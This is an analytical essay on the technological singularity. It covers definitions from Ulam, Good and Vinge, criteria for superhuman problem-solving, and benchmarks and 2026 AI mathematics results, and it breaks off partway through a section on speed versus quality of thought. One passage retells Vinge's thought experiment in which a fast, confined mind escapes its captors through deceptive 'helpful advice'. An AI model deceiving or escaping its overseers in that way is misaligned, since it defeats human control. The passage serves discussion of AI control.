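# The technological singularity as a threshold of superhuman problem-solving, and the limits of predicting what follows

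## The singularity and its proposed criteria

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces minds more capable than human ones, so that ordinary people no longer drive further progress. Most versions of the idea concern artificial intelligence, though some concern altered human brains or people closely joined to computers. Many writers add that nobody living before that point can foresee what comes after it. Mathematicians raised the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, a novelist gave it its present name in the early 1980s, and computer scientists, philosophers and economists have argued about it since.

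People who debate the singularity have sometimes meant different things by the term. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings and mentions critics who would drop the term altogether. The history of the word explains much of this confusion.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing, had died in 1957. Ulam, his friend and fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation with him about the acceleration of technology and the changes it was making to human life. Ulam wrote that these changes gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

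Ulam wrote this sentence, and he neither dated the conversation nor quoted from it. Later writers often treat the sentence as von Neumann's own, and Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, calls it von Neumann's canonical definition. The sentence does not mention thinking machines. It comes straight after a remark about von Neumann's fear that people might one day stop valuing abstract science.

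The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good defined this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine would design better machines than humans can, including machines better than itself. Those machines would do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

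Good's definition is demanding, since the machine must surpass the cleverest person at everything intellectual. His argument that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is weaker, because a machine that can design a slightly better machine starts a runaway only if the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next. In this passage, Good neither used the word "singularity" nor claimed that the outcome would be unforeseeable.

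Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints a 2001 interview in which Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He had reasoned that if people ever built a human-equivalent intelligence, things would soon be very different, and that the result would be in some sense unknowable because the creative impulse would no longer come from humans. In January 1983 he published a short article in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the article, he compared the coming transition to the inside of a black hole and wrote that the prospect was already troubling novelists, who could set an intelligible story more than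 a century ahead only if a nuclear war in between slowed things down.

Vinge gave a fuller statement ten years later, in a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected the event between 2005 and 2030. He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, whereas he wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity."

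Vinge described how the singularity might fail to happen. Hardware could stop improving because people cannot automate the design work. The world might still have extremely powerful signal processors, and people might remember the period as a golden age. But nothing would ever "wake up", so in Vinge's usage there would have been no singularity, however much wealth and technology the period produced.

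### Three senses of the word

By the 2000s, people were using "the singularity" for at least three different ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of artificial intelligence, sorted these ideas into schools and distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one in each.

*Accelerating change* is the sense of "singularity" associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the change people have seen in their own lifetimes is a poor guide to how much lies ahead. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, that forecasters can use to predict fairly exact dates for new inventions, including artificial intelligence.

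Good proposed the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that in turn improves intelligence. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The process then reaches superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive domains, before physical limits stop it.

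Yudkowsky credits Vinge with the *prediction horizon* sense of the singularity, which Yudkowsky calls the Event Horizon. This view holds that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and that once something smarter takes over that work, the future will be stranger than most science fiction. The strong version claims that the future after the creation of a superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable, because a forecaster would have to be at least as smart as that mind to know what it would do.

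Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. This contradicts the strong horizon claim because it is a forecast, and it contradicts the strong explosion claim because, on that claim, progress would stop following the old curve as soon as machines took over the research. Evidence for one sense of the singularity therefore does not transfer to the others. A chart of falling computer prices may support accelerating change, but it is not evidence that anything is impossible for humans to predict.

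Sandberg arrives at the same three groups. His longer list also includes senses that few people now intend, such as the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, or a crisis caused by too much complexity. He correctly notes that Vinge's 1993 essay mixes several meanings. The runaway, Good's feedback loop and an "opaque wall across the future" all appear in its first section. Yudkowsky calls the horizon the original meaning of the word. That fits the *Omni* article, but it fits Vinge's later writing less well, because there he named superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity and derived the difficulty of prediction from it.

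### What the mathematical and black-hole analogies convey

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, often because its value grows without limit. Growth models can have one. Sandberg discusses a standard equation for the growth of knowledge X over time t:

dX/dt = g·X^φ

The constant g sets the pace, and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps produce more. Growth is exponential when φ = 1. Starting from X = 1 with g = 0.05 per year, knowledge reaches about 2.7 after 20 years and never becomes infinite. With the same starting values and φ = 2, the solution is X = 1/(1 − 0.05t), which becomes infinite at 20 years. An exponential curve therefore has no singular point, however steep it is. Every stretch of it has the same shape, so the place where it seems to shoot upward depends on the scale of the graph.

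Sandberg notes that few if any writers believe progress will literally become infinite. In his view, a model that reaches infinity may fit growth up to some date, after which factors the model leaves out take over. Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, draws a harsher lesson from physics. When a physical theory predicts a division by zero, the theory has failed and new regularities set in, and Hut concludes that predictions of a technological singularity are wrong in the same way. This is a good objection to anyone who extrapolates a curve to infinity, but Vinge was not doing that. Vinge (2005) explained in a talk that nothing need become infinite, and that he had borrowed the mathematical term for a place where the rules profoundly change. Hut's point also limits what can be inferred from Vinge's usage, since the failure of an old model does not prove that a better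 one is impossible.

Kurzweil takes the comparison further in the *Singularity is Near Epilogue*, speculating that a future intelligence might create and colonise new universes, and so exceed any given finite level, as a function does near a mathematical singularity. The parallel is loose because steady linear growth also passes every finite level if it has unlimited time. A function approaching a mathematical singularity does so before a fixed date.

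Black holes provide a different analogy, which the name "singularity" obscures. A black hole's singularity is at its centre, where density and the curvature of space-time become infinite or, as Eden prefers, meaningless. The event horizon is what blocks the view, because no light or other signal from inside it can reach an outside observer. Vinge's 1983 article described a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", but the impenetrability he meant is a property of the event horizon.

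The comparison to an event horizon rightly suggests that events may follow ordinary laws and still lie beyond a forecaster's view, but it misleads in other ways. An event horizon permanently hides its interior from outsiders, whereas people who live through a technological transition will see at least some of what happens. Forecasts also usually get worse gradually rather than at a sharp boundary. And an event horizon does not hide everything, because an outside observer can still measure a black hole's mass, charge and spin.

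An older use of the word in physics refers to another source of unpredictability. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes the "singular points" of the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, such as a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside or a spark in a forest. Prediction fails in these cases because an imperceptible difference in the cause leads to very different outcomes, even when no superior intelligence is involved. A society close to building superhuman machines might be hard to forecast for Maxwell's reason, for Vinge's, or for both, and the word "singularity" covers all three possibilities.

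### The four criteria

The Singularity, with a capital, will mean the point at which four conditions hold together:

- *Superhuman problem-solving.* Machines solve problems that lie beyond human ability.
- *Better thinking.* The machines' thinking is better than human thinking and would remain so if humans could think just as fast, which is the difference between what Vinge calls strong and weak superhumanity.
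- *Control.* Machines direct much of economic and social life, a condition close to what the physicist Michael Nielsen calls Dominant AI.
- *Wide deployment.* Such machines are in use across society, and not only in a laboratory or two.

This working definition draws on Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Sandberg, who each supply parts of it or similar ideas, though none of them sets out all four conditions as a definition. The closest published formulation is Eden's claim that all careful accounts of the singularity combine superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity.

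Unlike Eden's formula, the four criteria require neither a particular speed nor a break in history. A Singularity could therefore arrive over a weekend or over forty years. Eden cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts both acceleration and the coming of superintelligence but denies that this step need be more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier rises in complexity. That makes him a critic of the singularity under Eden's formula, though he could consistently expect one under the four criteria.

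The working definition is also stricter than the older ones because it includes control and deployment, which depend on the world around a machine as well as on the machine itself. A single ultraintelligent machine in a locked room would satisfy Good's definition and have the superhumanity that Vinge called the essence. It would not bring about the Singularity under the four criteria, because nobody would yet have handed it any part of the economy.

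### Whether unpredictability belongs to the definition

The criteria leave out the feature that many people think of first. In a 1998 reply to Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims about the singularity, and Sandberg credits him with first noting these three main groups of meanings. Verticality is the claim that technical development becomes extremely fast, Superintelligence is the claim that superhuman intelligence comes into existence, and Unpredictability is the claim that people cannot know what the world will be like after the singularity. Bostrom understood Unpredictability as a very strong claim, much stronger than the claim that people now know little about that world.

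Bostrom then asked Vinge to suppose that progress becomes extremely fast and superintelligence arrives, but people turn out to have predicted the results fairly well. Was there no singularity, or was there one that Vinge was wrong about? Bostrom granted that the question is purely verbal. It still needs an answer, because people who answer it differently will misunderstand each other.

The second answer is better. It makes unpredictability a further claim about the Singularity, not part of the definition. If it were part of the definition, one successful forecast could mean that no Singularity had occurred, even if superhuman machines existed. The opposite mistake is more common. Someone shows that superhuman machines are likely, calls their arrival "the singularity", and then concludes without further argument that no one can say anything about the aftermath. Yudkowsky complains that many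 definitions of the word lack separate premises and conclusions. Keeping the four criteria separate from the argument that humans cannot predict a better problem-solver meets this complaint. However, this reading departs from the 1983 *Omni* article, whose main point was that the future would be impenetrable.

The departure is smaller than it looks when compared with Vinge's later wording. In *Singularity*, written in September 1998 after days of debate about his essay on a mailing list, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two claims. He held that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that the form of the world afterwards was "not at all specified or restricted". He then ranked the possibilities, putting a very fast takeoff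 through networks of many small devices first and no singularity at all, because programmers fail to manage the complexity of software, second.

In posts to that list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson replied with some exasperation that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." His complaint was reasonable with regard to dates and speeds, since the two claims give no speed and only a very vague date. But the second claim still has content, which is that superhuman progress would be qualitatively less understandable to people than earlier advances were. "Less understandable" is a matter of degree, unlike "unknowable," so a person can accept the claim and still expect to foresee a good deal.

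## Superhuman problem-solving

Whether a machine can solve problems beyond human ability depends on which humans it has to beat, and on how many kinds of problem. In 1996 a computer program settled an open problem in algebra, but nobody took that for the Singularity. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. Whether either event meets the criterion depends on how those two conditions are set.

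### Problems, budgets and comparators

A problem consists of a starting situation, a goal, and a way to test whether a proposed solution reaches the goal. A mathematical conjecture has all three, and so does a chess position, because the rules determine who has won. "Make this city a better place to live" has no agreed test, so people who dispute whether a machine does it better than the mayor will soon be arguing about the goal.

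Problem-solving ability is the share of problems of a given kind that a solver gets right within a fixed budget of time, money and attempts. Without a limit on the budget, a program that tried every possible proof in order of length would wrongly count as able, because it would eventually prove every theorem that has a proof.

An ability is superhuman if it exceeds a human standard, usually that of a typical person, the best expert, a team, or humanity with its tools. Chess engines surpassed these standards at different times.

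Chess programs could beat a typical player decades before IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The margin has since grown. The best engines are now several hundred Elo rating points ahead of the best people, though this figure is rough because engines and people rarely play each other. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. The expected score is about 0.09 for a gap of 400 rating points and less than 0.02 for a gap of 700.

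Adding more people helps less than one might expect. In 1999 Kasparov won an online game against tens of thousands of players who voted on each of their moves. An engine that far outclasses him would presumably beat such a crowd too. People with tools were harder to beat. In 2005 two amateurs using several ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. An engine of that period could therefore outplay the best human expert and still lose to people with their own engines.

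Comparing an engine with humanity and its tools makes sense only if people have every tool except that engine and others of its generation. If people could use the engine itself, it could never win, because they could copy its moves.

The range of problems matters as much as the opponent. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) lists the theorem prover EQP among the milestones of AI because in 1996 it proved the Robbins conjecture, an important open problem. EQP beat humanity with its tools on that problem, but it worked only on problems about equations, and a child could beat it at almost everything else. "Superhuman" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the opponent, the range of problems and the budget. A superhuman program also need not be perfect. The paper mentions the draughts program Chinook, which was world champion in 1994,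 although its makers did not prove until 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw.

### Bostrom's definition and a universal measure

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This excludes the chess program Deep Fritz, whose ability is limited to one domain. But the definition doesn't specify which humans to compare against, so "human" performance could mean an average person's. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) is clearer on this point, defining a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills.

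A machine could outdo the best chemist at chemistry and still fall short of a large laboratory, and firms and markets already solve problems that no single person could. The best teams are a more relevant comparison than the best individuals for claims about who drives progress, because teams do most of the work that machines would have to take over.

"Greatly exceeds" also needs a scale. Eden describes superintelligence as the level at which measures such as IQ lose their meaning. IQ would lose its meaning because a score states a person's rank among other people, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If scores follow a normal curve, fewer than one person in 70 billion would reach 200, so no population is large enough to calibrate such a score.

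The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale that does not refer to humans at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define the intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, Υ (upsilon) is its score, and μ is an environment, which can be anything that returns observations and rewards when the agent acts, such as a game or a maze. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with a limit on the total reward available in each. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine. The score is the sum of the agent's expected rewards across all environments in E, each multiplied by that environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).

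The weights have to be unequal because, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, no uniform average exists over infinitely many environments of unbounded complexity. Legg and Hutter chose weights that halve with every extra bit of description. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of about a billionth. This builds in Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, by assuming that success in simple worlds is better evidence of intelligence than success in complicated ones. That assumption is defensible as a principle of learning, but it fits human concerns badly. Running a hospital takes a very long description, so it would add almost nothing to the score.

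The weights also depend on the reference machine. Switching machines changes every K by no more than a constant c bits, so mathematicians usually ignore the choice. But a change of c bits can change a weight by a factor of up to 2^c, which is about a million when c is 20. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion of picking the universal machine with the fewest states. It adds that AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, is guaranteed the top score when the agent and the measure share a reference machine.

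Nobody can compute the measure exactly. Finding the shortest program that produces an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) therefore considers using weights that favour environments a computer can produce quickly. A practical test could also run an agent on a large sample of simulated environments, though its results would depend on the weights and sample chosen.

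A machine could outscore every human on the universal measure and still not meet Bostrom's definition. The measure is a sum, so an agent that is hopeless at medicine or diplomacy can make up for it with success in other environments. Bostrom's definition does not allow that trade-off because it requires superiority in nearly every domain. It therefore fits the criterion better, although it leaves the margin of superiority and the list of domains vague.

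Lara and colleagues propose what they call a formal metric of the singularity. They start nine abilities at a subjective probability of 50%, use Bayes' theorem to raise some of these figures in light of successes such as Deep Blue's, and average the results to get a probability of about 83% that general AI will arrive. This figure is a degree of belief that depends on the chosen inputs, and it does not measure how well any machine solves problems.

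### Narrow superiority and uneven ability

A pocket calculator does long division faster than any human, but it does not meet the criterion, partly because a patient person could get the same answers by the same method. A chess engine comes closer, since it finds moves that the best players miss however long they think, but its skill is limited to chess. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and skill at chess does not provide that ability.

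Present AI systems are harder to judge because, unlike a chess engine, they work in many fields, and they are better at some than others. Suppose a system outperforms the best human teams in nine fields out of ten but does worse than an average person in the tenth. It is superhuman if judged by its average across the fields, but subhuman if judged by its weakest field. The better measure depends on whether strength in one field can replace strength in another. If it can, as when a machine finds by calculation what a chemist would have found by experiment, the average is a fair guide. If a job needs every skill in turn, the weakest one limits the result unless people do that part of the work.

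A useful version of the criterion therefore requires machines to beat the best human teams, equipped with all earlier tools, in most of the fields on which progress depends. A machine could meet this demanding standard and still fail at some tasks that people find easy. When a company announces that its model has beaten experts on a test, readers can use the standard to identify what evidence is missing.

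### Tests whose answers people know

METR, a research organisation, measures what AI agents can do in terms of human working time. Its staff find or estimate how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run a model on the tasks and fit a curve of its success rate against human time. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, from 2025, has one of 214 minutes. In the same analysis, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

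By May 2026, the best models failed at too few of METR's tasks for researchers to locate the 50% point reliably. METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Adding longer tasks would fix that, but the scale has a more basic limit. METR rates a task by how long a person needs to complete it, so it cannot rate a problem that no person can solve. The comparison is with one skilled worker, and a model does not reliably match that worker at its time horizon, where it fails half the time on tasks the worker can finish. Time horizons show how fast AI systems are approaching human performance on long tasks, but they could not show when a system crosses the threshold that the criterion describes.

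FrontierMath Tier 4 has a similar ceiling. Its research-level mathematics problems have unpublished answers, known to the experts who set them. When Epoch AI, a research institute, launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch corrected the set in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and kept 43 problems in Tier 4. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Few mathematicians, if any, could do as well across so many specialities, so Astra probably outperforms any single expert on this test, though not the experts as a group, since they had already solved the problems they set.

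### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems remove this ceiling but raise a new difficulty, which Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and some stayed open mainly because few people had tried them. For its benchmark, Epoch asked Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems, to choose the most significant and difficult of the 652 that remained unsolved in August 2026, and he chose 68. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

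Of the first five models that Epoch ran, only GPT-6 Astra solved any of the problems. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample for $218 and proved another for $247, which gave it a score of 3%. Less systematic attempts with larger budgets brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra solved one of the five problems in all six attempts, and two others in only one attempt out of three. It did better on these five than everyone who had worked on them with earlier tools, but no better on the other 63.

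The score may understate its mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean is a large task. Epoch cites an earlier AI result, on a problem about distances between points, where the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that the total solved by people and AI systems had since risen to 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

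That release contained 722 mathematics papers. According to the mathematics blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of them came with some Lean code, and by mid-November OpenAI's authors or others had withdrawn three of the rest because of a sign error. Lean code guarantees a result only once someone has confirmed that it compiles, proves the intended statement and uses no illegitimate shortcut, and in many of these cases nobody had yet checked this systematically. The 722 papers are therefore claims that differ in importance and in how well anyone has checked them.

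OpenAI's best-known claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, asks whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI reported that about 10,000 cooperating agents had found a proof that it can, some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, moved agents to it after a success on related equations, and passed useful ideas between groups. If all 10,000 agents had run for the whole period, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, so it is fairer to compare them with a large team of mathematicians than with a single brilliant one.

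The proof covers versions "C" and "D" of the official problem, in which a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the versions without such a force. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

The theorem has been checked more thoroughly than the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that the two give different proofs. In one estimate, the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function to bound the result, while the Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. The three researchers accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that checking one proof does not check the other. Even so, OpenAI's agents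 went further on the forced versions than mathematicians had with earlier tools.

OpenAI announced another partial solution to a Millennium problem on 26 October. The problem concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its first half asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound, and its second half concerns the masses of the particles the theory predicts. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof of the first half on 10 November. They checked that the Lean code matched the problem but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. The second half remains open.

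The Riemann Hypothesis, a claim about how evenly the prime numbers spread out, is the most firmly verified of these results. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Experts had already vetted that statement. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one. No person has read the whole proof, so whether anyone understands it is a separate question.

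Here a person and a machine together outdid everyone before them, so the result does not show what the machine could have done alone. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version he understood, after which Anthropic's model Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me". On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a Navier–Stokes result without an outside force. That claim was much less secure because it depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

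All of these open-problem results beat the human record, but that does not show that people could not have solved the problems. According to Mint, the Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten said of Balaban's programme that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s." The Riemann Hypothesis may provide a direct test. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are working through a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI. If his proof is correct, it will show that people could solve the problem without AI, but an error in it would not show that they couldn't, because another person might have succeeded later.

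A list of solved problems may never be enough to confirm that AI is "beyond human ability" in the strictest sense. It is more practical to compare AI systems with the best human teams under a stated budget, and on some major problems in mathematics AI systems, often with human direction, have now outperformed that standard. Mathematics is an unusually favourable field, however, because software such as Lean can reject thousands of wrong proofs and keep the one that works. The newsletter *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. No equivalent software exists for checking attempts to plan a wedding, treat a patient or negotiate a treaty.

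## Better thinking as distinct from faster thinking

A machine can reach an answer before a person does by running through the same steps faster or by taking better steps. Only better steps count towards the second criterion for the Singularity, so anyone applying it needs a way to exclude the effect of speed.

### Vinge's fast dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a fuller text of his NASA talk, Vinge (1993) distinguished better thinking from faster thinking while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned at home, with a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely devise "helpful advice" that also happened to free them. Vinge used the term weakly superhuman for a mind like this, which thinks as a person does, only faster.

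A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind sped up a million-fold would experience a year in about 32 seconds of outside time. It would experience ten years in a little over five minutes, leaving its captors only that long to notice anything. A thousand years would take just under nine hours. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but in three weeks it would experience more than 57,000 years.

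Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book with the same figure, a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. At a mere ten thousand times human speed, Bostrom wrote, a mind could finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon and watch a falling teacup for several hours. (A cup that falls one metre would in fact take about 75 minutes.)

Vinge wrote that strong superhumanity would be "more than cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent ...". He admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but asked whether running a dog's mind at very high speed, through a thousand years of a dog's life, would produce any human insight.

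At a million times normal speed, the dog would live its thousand years in about nine hours. It would still have no language for stating a general rule and no way to write down what it learned. Its surroundings would not help either, since a one-second whistle would last more than eleven days for the dog. Even if its world sped up too, the dog would only get more of the usual experience of dogs. A contributor to the 1998 debate about Vinge's essay similarly argued that if programmers can model the mind of a small insect today, a million times more memory and speed will give them a lot of very fast insects.

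Vinge added that the result might be different if a dog mind were "cleverly rewired" before being run at high speed. Speed multiplies what a mind can already do, so it becomes valuable once the mind can do the task.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) later used the example of a dog to argue against the singularity, which he takes to be the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. According to the summary in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he argues that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. This is a good answer to anyone who expects superintelligence to follow from faster chips alone, but not to Vinge, who used the dog to make the same point and expected the Singularity to come from better minds. The argument also doesn't show that fast minds are harmless,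 and the review notes that a large difference in speed would make a machine with general intelligence very hard for people to control.

### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a post written for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the book's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, even if it is no faster than they are at other tasks. The speed form is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity, and the quality form to his strong superhumanity.

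A fast mind can usually replace a group. If a job would take one person a thousand years, a mind running a thousand times faster finishes it in one year by doing the parts one after another. A thousand people may not manage that, because some parts have to wait for others. If a share p of the work can be split among N people and the rest cannot, the group is faster than one person by a factor of

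1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law. With p = 0.9 and N = 1,000, the factor is about 9.9, and adding more people cannot raise it above 10.

The reading-group post says that groups may have an advantage because their members have different knowledge and approaches, but that a single fast mind could also take different approaches at different times. However, that mind could take only the approaches that occurred to it. A mathematician with a blind spot may still have it on the ten-thousandth attempt, while a colleague might not share it.

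Adding more minds may also help little for other reasons. A commenter on the post reports counting entries on four lists of significant advances and finding that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter guesses that the number of scientists grew about as fast. The commenter blames a field's limited attention for new results, while others reply that earlier scientists made the easiest discoveries. The count is informal, and any list that gives each period similar space would produce the same pattern, so it is weak evidence that additional scientists achieve nothing.

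It is harder for speed or numbers to replace quality. Bostrom compares people with other animals, and people who have particular mental abilities with people who lack them. A thousand chimpanzees could not do the work of one chemist. Quality cannot always replace speed either, since a profound but slow mind could not steady an aircraft in a gust of wind.

Bostrom argued that the three forms of superintelligence differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each is suited to, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. This is plausible for a human mind running a million times faster, which might well design something better than itself after a few thousand subjective years of research on intelligence. But a dog's mind running just as fast would never design anything. The claim of equal indirect reach therefore assumes that the original mind is already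 good enough to do research on minds.

### Counting the steps

One can test whether a machine thinks better than a person or only faster by measuring how many times longer the person needs to match the machine on problems of different sizes. If that factor is the same for every size, the machine is only faster. If it keeps growing with problem size, no fixed speed-up explains the difference.

A room has n switches and about as many lamps. Each lamp is connected to some of the switches and lights up when an odd number of those switches are on. The task is to find a setting that lights every lamp. The obvious method is to try all 2^n settings in turn. A computer that checks a billion settings a second would take about 13 days for 50 switches and about 37,000 years for 70.

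A computer a million times faster could try every combination of 70 switches in about two weeks. But each extra switch doubles the work, and a million is about 2^20, so in any given amount of time the faster computer can handle only about 20 more switches than the original.

A student who knows some linear algebra would treat each lamp as an equation and eliminate the switches one at a time. Gaussian elimination, as this method is called, takes roughly n^3 steps for n switches. For 70 switches that is 343,000 steps, which the original slow computer can do in less than a millisecond. k(n) is then about 2^n/n^3, or 9 billion for 50 switches and more than 3,000 trillion for 70. The student's advantage is one of quality because, as the number of switches grows, it eventually exceeds any fixed difference in speed.

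Many search problems have no known shortcut as good as this. Many scheduling and route-planning puzzles, for example, belong to a class called NP-complete problems. Most computer scientists doubt that any method can solve every case of such a problem in a number of steps limited to a fixed power of n. The computer scientist Drew McDermott set a standard for self-improving programs that requires them to solve these problems efficiently. Muehlhauser (2012) replies that an intelligence explosion does not depend on meeting this standard, since a program would only have to improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans.

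A better search method can greatly increase the size of problem a solver can handle, even if the number of steps still grows exponentially. Suppose a solver learns to recognise hopeless options early, so that its search takes 1.1^n steps instead of 2^n. The number of steps once needed for n = 50 is now enough for n = 363.

Wilks (2019), an AI researcher, reaches a similar view. He argues that recognising a pattern depends on efficient and reliable retrieval from memory. Enough parallel hardware can always increase raw speed, so he finds it hard to relate speed itself to any advance in a program's intelligence.

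### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Logic supplies a more extreme case. In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a stronger formal system can prove some results in far fewer steps than a weaker one, even when both can prove them. A standard example concerns Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers, and this sentence:

"Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols."

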